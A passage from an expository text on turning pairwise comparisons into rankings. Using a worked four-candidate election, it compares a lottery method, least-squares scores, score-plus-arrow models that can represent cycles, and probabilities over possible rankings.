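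Under this lottery, a candidate can gain support and become less likely to win. If A beat B by 3 instead of 1, the probabilities would become 3/13 for A, 7/13 for B and 3/13 for D. A's chance would fall, and D's would more than double although no vote about D had changed. The zero for C is also uninformative, because if several candidates had a probability of zero, the lottery wouldn't show which of them was best.

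After a single draw, a majority will still prefer some other candidate to the winner. The lottery is easier to defend when the same decision comes up repeatedly or when we can divide the prize. The foundation could treat the probabilities as budget shares and give 27% to A, 64% to B, nothing to C and 9% to D. That is far more unequal than the least-squares division, and the foundation might reasonably object to giving C nothing when C beats D by 9.

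The lottery handles irrelevant items better than least squares does. Removing C or adding a copy of it changes none of the other probabilities. In the least-squares ranking, removing C moved D from below A and B to first place, and adding a copy of C put A ahead of B.

### More than one score for each item

A single score can't represent a cycle, but several numbers per item can. As in the planar model described earlier, we can give each item an arrow $(x_i, y_i)$, and then combine the arrows with ordinary scores:

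$$X_{ij} = s_i - s_j + x_i y_j - y_i x_j.$$

For the election, the least-squares scores and one arrow per candidate reproduce all six margins exactly:

| | Score | Arrow |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1.25 | (1, 0) |
| **B** | 1.75 | (0, 1.5) |
| **C** | −1.75 | (−1, 8) |
| **D** | −1.25 | (0, −9.5) |

D's score is 2.5 below A's, but the arrows add 9.5 in D's favour, which gives the observed margin of 7. The table uses twelve numbers to reproduce six comparisons, so here it is longer than a list of the comparisons. With many items it can be much shorter, although a larger matrix may need more than one arrow per item.

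We need the ordinary scores as well as the arrows to represent an item that beats every member of a cycle. With arrows alone, an item beats those less than half a turn counterclockwise from it. The arrows of items in a cycle point all the way round, so no further arrow can beat them all. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that more dimensions help, but that for any fixed number of them, there is some cycle whose members cannot all be beaten by another item. Giving that item a high enough score lets it beat them all. The paper uses scores and arrows together to predict which of two answers from a language model people will prefer, and reports better accuracy than with either alone.

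These models preserve the cycle and can predict individual comparisons, but they don't produce a new ranking, because ordering the items by $s_i$ returns the least-squares ranking. The arrows' coordinates also have no natural meaning. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle changes the coordinates but leaves every predicted margin the same, so we can't read the first coordinate as "experience" or the second as "honesty".

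### Probabilities over several rankings

Another option is to report how likely each ranking is. Magnot's model of noisy judgements estimates the size of the errors and then assigns probabilities to the possible rankings. This is useful when two scores are so close that a small error could reverse their order.

If we simplify by treating the whole cyclic part of the running example as noise, its variance is 249/3 = 83 per comparison, a standard deviation of about 9. The fitted lead of B over A is only 0.5, with a standard error of 6.4. Assuming normal errors and no prior preference for any ranking, the probability that B is better than A is about 53%, and the probability that B is better than C is about 71%. The full least-squares ranking B, A, D, C has a probability of only about 9%, compared with 4% if all 24 rankings were equally likely.

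These figures are less misleading than a bare ranking, but they depend on the assumption that every item has a true score. Magnot's model doesn't allow for a real cycle, so the probabilities of all the rankings add up to 1 even when no ranking fits. The model of Okahara and colleagues can assign some or all of the probability to there being no ranking. The assumption of noise is wrong for the election, because the votes were counted exactly. Of the 27 voters, 14 prefer A to B, so the 53% for B over A doesn't measure uncertainty about what the voters prefer.
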